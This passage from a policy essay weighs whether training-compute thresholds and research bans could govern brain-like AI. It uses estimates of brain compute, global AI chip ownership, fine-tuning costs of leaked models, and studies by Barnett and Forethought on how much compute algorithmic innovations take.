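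A run of 10^24 FLOP would fall just outside the proposed ban, but the estimate of the compute in one upbringing could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's speed, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP over a billion seconds. That range extends from the lowest threshold in the table to the highest, so which rules would apply to a learner as efficient as a person depends on unsettled neuroscience.

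If training a general learning system from scratch takes 10^27 FLOP, every threshold would catch it, though if the compute needed fell threefold each year, it would drop below California's threshold in about two years. If training takes 10^30 FLOP, the thresholds hardly matter, because all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, working together, would need about four years to do it.

### How many chips it takes, and who has them

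A threshold also works only if someone notices when a developer crosses it. The next table shows how long different clusters take to reach a threshold at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the times.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 H100s | 29 days | 8 years | 7,900 years |
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
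| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Ten H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, could train Byrnes's system in about two months. Each chip draws up to about 700 watts, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, so ten would need about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as half a dozen electric ovens. An inspector looking for unusual power use would not find them. The run would need approval under the draft treaty, but the treaty would also let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so the run could take place on hardware that nobody inspects.

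A run of 10^24 FLOP is easier to detect. Finishing it in a month would require 1,000 H100s, which cost at least $25 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP in three months would take more than 300,000, and very few companies have that many.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's supply in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak 8-bit speed with an H100's. About 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were in operation. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If the total kept growing at that rate through 2026, it would now be around 50 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's custom chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter of 2026, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

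According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents and that Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the total. In a newer count by location, published in *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) find that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

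That concentration helps a government find the largest runs, but it helps much less with small ones. If small owners held only 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, they would have the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, enough for 20,000 groups of ten. The big cloud companies also rent out much of their capacity. They know who their customers are, but an order for ten chips for two months wouldn't stand out.

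Gaming chips add to the problem. Epoch AI counts only chips made for AI, so it leaves out cards like the RTX 4090, which has about a twelfth of an H100's 16-bit speed. Byrnes mentions in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to individuals.

No one has an exact count of AI chips. In Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips, the top of the 90% range is typically twice the bottom. Its ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips, though it cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers took more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024 despite American export controls. A treaty register with physical inspections would be more accurate than these estimates, but accounting for every group of ten chips would be very demanding.

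### Byrnes's view of regulation

Byrnes concludes in *Foom & Doom 1* that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world will probably be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what code they run. In his view, a group of ten H100s is "all-but-impossible to track or govern".

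The chip figures make his number of actors plausible if his estimate of training compute is right. Even at a higher estimate, many organisations could afford the compute. In the comments, Greenblatt takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP as a rough figure for a human lifetime and puts the price at about $200,000 in 2025. He expects the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

Byrnes also expects governments to have very little time to respond. He thinks that a brain-like system could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years, and perhaps within a single training run. Developers might not release anything in between, because with such low compute costs they wouldn't need early revenue, and their engineers would rather spend their time improving the system. Rules that apply when a company releases a model, such as California's requirement to publish a report, would then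 take effect too late.

Existing campaigns against AI development may not help either, because they focus on language models. Byrnes says researchers looking for a replacement for language models can agree with the campaigners and present their own work as the safer option. These researchers already describe their work with words such as "controllability" and "robustness". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken. But he thinks some modest measures would help a little, such as a public assurance that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

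Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a small developer's system could be dangerous even if large developers always have stronger ones, because the danger depends on what the system can do in absolute terms. An AI that does science as well as von Neumann could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic. Some people think that large developers, if they are responsible, could perhaps use their stronger systems to protect everyone else. Byrnes doubts that powerful institutions would do this, since they haven't managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

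The comparison is a good reason not to rely on large developers, but it doesn't show that they would fail, because strong AI might make defences such as vaccines much faster to develop. If AI did speed them up, rules for large developers would still be worth having even though they missed small developers.

### Leaked models and fine-tuning

Even if only a few closely watched companies could afford to train a general system, Byrnes expects its parameters to end up on the dark web sooner or later. Anyone who obtained them could fine-tune the system, which he thinks carries similar risks to training a new one and takes far less compute.

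The 6 × parameters × tokens rule shows how much less. If the leaked system had 10^12 active parameters and someone fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens, the extra training would take:

6 × 10^12 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than a millionth of a 10^27 FLOP training run and less than a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. It is also far below one third of the original model's training compute, the level at which the European Commission would treat the person as the provider of a new model.

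Byrnes suggests that the amount of compute needed to train from scratch may therefore not matter much for regulation. This seems too strong. If training takes a lot of compute, a threshold identifies the companies whose parameters are worth stealing, and the government can require them to protect those parameters, as the EU does above 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders can't fine-tune a model while its parameters stay secure. If training takes little compute, good security at a few companies can't prevent other people from training their own systems. But Byrnes is right that a threshold does little once a dangerous model has leaked.

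### Whether large early versions would give time

Thresholds are more likely to catch a new method if, as Greenblatt argues, its first versions will need large clusters. Suppose the first version takes 10^27 FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table. If the requirement then fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below 10^26 after about two years, 10^25 after about four and 10^24 after about six.

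Under current laws, that would give officials a visible example of the new method and some time to lower the thresholds. A cap at 10^24 FLOP could delay the method more, because developers wouldn't be allowed to build the first version. They would have to make the method a thousand times more efficient through smaller experiments, without seeing the full version work.

These periods could be much shorter. If later developers improved on the first version by a factor of 16 a year, the rate at which they have caught up with existing language models, the three steps would take about two and a half years in total. Byrnes thinks the method might never pass through a large and inefficient stage, in which case the thresholds would give no warning.

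The delay also depends on whether limits on compute make new methods harder to discover. If researchers can find them in small experiments, a cap on large training runs may not slow the search much.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first study to measure how much compute such discoveries have taken. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the 2025 draft treaty. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including ones from the earlier models they were built on. He chose open models because their developers had described their methods in detail.

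For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer experiments, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, including tests with parts of the design removed. They ran on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Ten H100s could repeat all of them in about three hours.

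Developing some innovations takes many chips but very little compute. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among chips, took negligible compute, but its developers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Many of these only rearranged the same arithmetic, so researchers could check that the result was unchanged without training a whole model.

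Barnett found that about half of the innovations used no more compute than training GPT-2 did, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. About half used hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

The limits he tested are stricter than those in the draft treaty. His limit on operations, GPT-2's training compute, is a fifth of the treaty's monitoring threshold, and his limit of eight H100s is half the number that anyone could keep outside a monitored site. His limit on operations also covers all the experiments behind an innovation, while the treaty's thresholds apply to individual training runs.

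The study treats every innovation as equally important, so it is hard to tell how much progress a limit would have prevented. The GPT-2 limit would have allowed the transformer, which accounts for most of the measured gain in efficiency. That limit would have ruled out the experiments that led to the Chinchilla rule, since the Chinchilla model alone took nearly 300 times as much compute as GPT-2.

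Barnett's totals could also be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an innovation still helps in large models. But researchers with less compute would probably plan more carefully and stop unpromising experiments sooner. He covers only pretraining, and because he chose open models, he leaves out methods that companies like OpenAI and Google keep secret.

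Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the compute used in experiments rose 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware rose 2.1-fold. Computing speed per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might then slow progress. But researchers may need much less compute than they choose to use when they have plenty, which is what the trend measures.

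### Whether small experiments are enough

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a more hopeful view of caps. It starts from the finding that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute. If training runs grow as they actually did, training efficiency rises about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. If they stay at 10^18 FLOP, it rises only 155-fold, and the compute requirement halves about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

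Forethought infers that a firm cap on training runs would work better than people have assumed, and that governments would have less need to ban research. With a 13-month halving time, the compute needed for a given ability falls only 1.9-fold a year, while the draft treaty bases its research ban on a threefold fall. Over three years, the largest cluster that inspectors could safely ignore would shrink from 16 H100s to two or three at the slower rate, or to less than one at the faster rate.

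That is a useful delay, but the cluster still shrinks. The rate for training runs of 10^18 FLOP may also not apply to a cap of 10^24, which is a million times higher. Developers at the cap would already have most of the transformer's advantage, and nobody has measured how quickly methods would improve from there. Forethought thinks the most important kinds of reinforcement learning probably also work better at scale, but says the evidence is inconclusive.

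The analysis gives less reason for optimism about plans that try to slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow. One such plan, AI 2040, would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought expects good ideas to become easier to notice as compute increases. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now outperform an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, so its inventor would be very unlikely to miss the improvement.

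Barnett and Forethought mostly describe different effects of a cap. Barnett's data suggest that researchers could still discover many new methods in small experiments. Forethought argues that some of those methods would be worth less if nobody could use them in large training runs. The transformer fits both accounts. By Forethought's figures, it was already 28 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about four minutes. Researchers under a strict cap could still have seen that advantage, but developers could not have gotten the much larger gains that came later.

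Neither finding is very reassuring about a brain-like system. All of Barnett's innovations improved language models, so they don't show how much experimentation a different kind of learner would take. Forethought's case for relying on caps assumes that future methods will also work best at large scale. Byrnes predicts a method that works extremely well with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP wouldn't prevent its use or reduce its benefits. If he is right, Forethought's reason for relaxing limits on research doesn't apply.

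A strict cap might even make such a method more likely. Barnett points out that researchers who are short of compute would have more reason to look for innovations that take little compute to develop and that suit small systems. Most of the money and talent in AI now goes into methods that benefit from huge data centres. If governments blocked this work, some of the researchers doing it would presumably start looking for methods that don't need such data centres.

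### Adding limits on research

For this reason, Barnett recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal limits on research, as the draft treaty does. Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to be practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also cite existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

Byrnes thinks such limits are so unlikely that they are hardly worth discussing. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the work that leads to a new kind of AI as researchers playing with small models and publishing their results online. He finds it hard to imagine governments treating those papers like nuclear secrets. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm still spread, and the restrictions were ruled unconstitutional.

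The nuclear comparison is also weak because a bomb needs rare material that inspectors can look for, whereas a learning algorithm that takes little compute would need only ordinary chips. Scher and colleagues' estimate of how many people have the skills also covers current AI research. A ban on brain-like AI would have to cover parts of neuroscience too, and officials would struggle to tell a dangerous theory of the cortex from medical research.

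The low monitoring threshold could still help enforce a research ban. Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would check that a developer was using only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. Byrnes's system would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so inspectors would check it if its developers asked for approval. If they didn't ask, or if they made the training twice as efficient, inspectors would need an informant or an intelligence agency to learn that the system existed.
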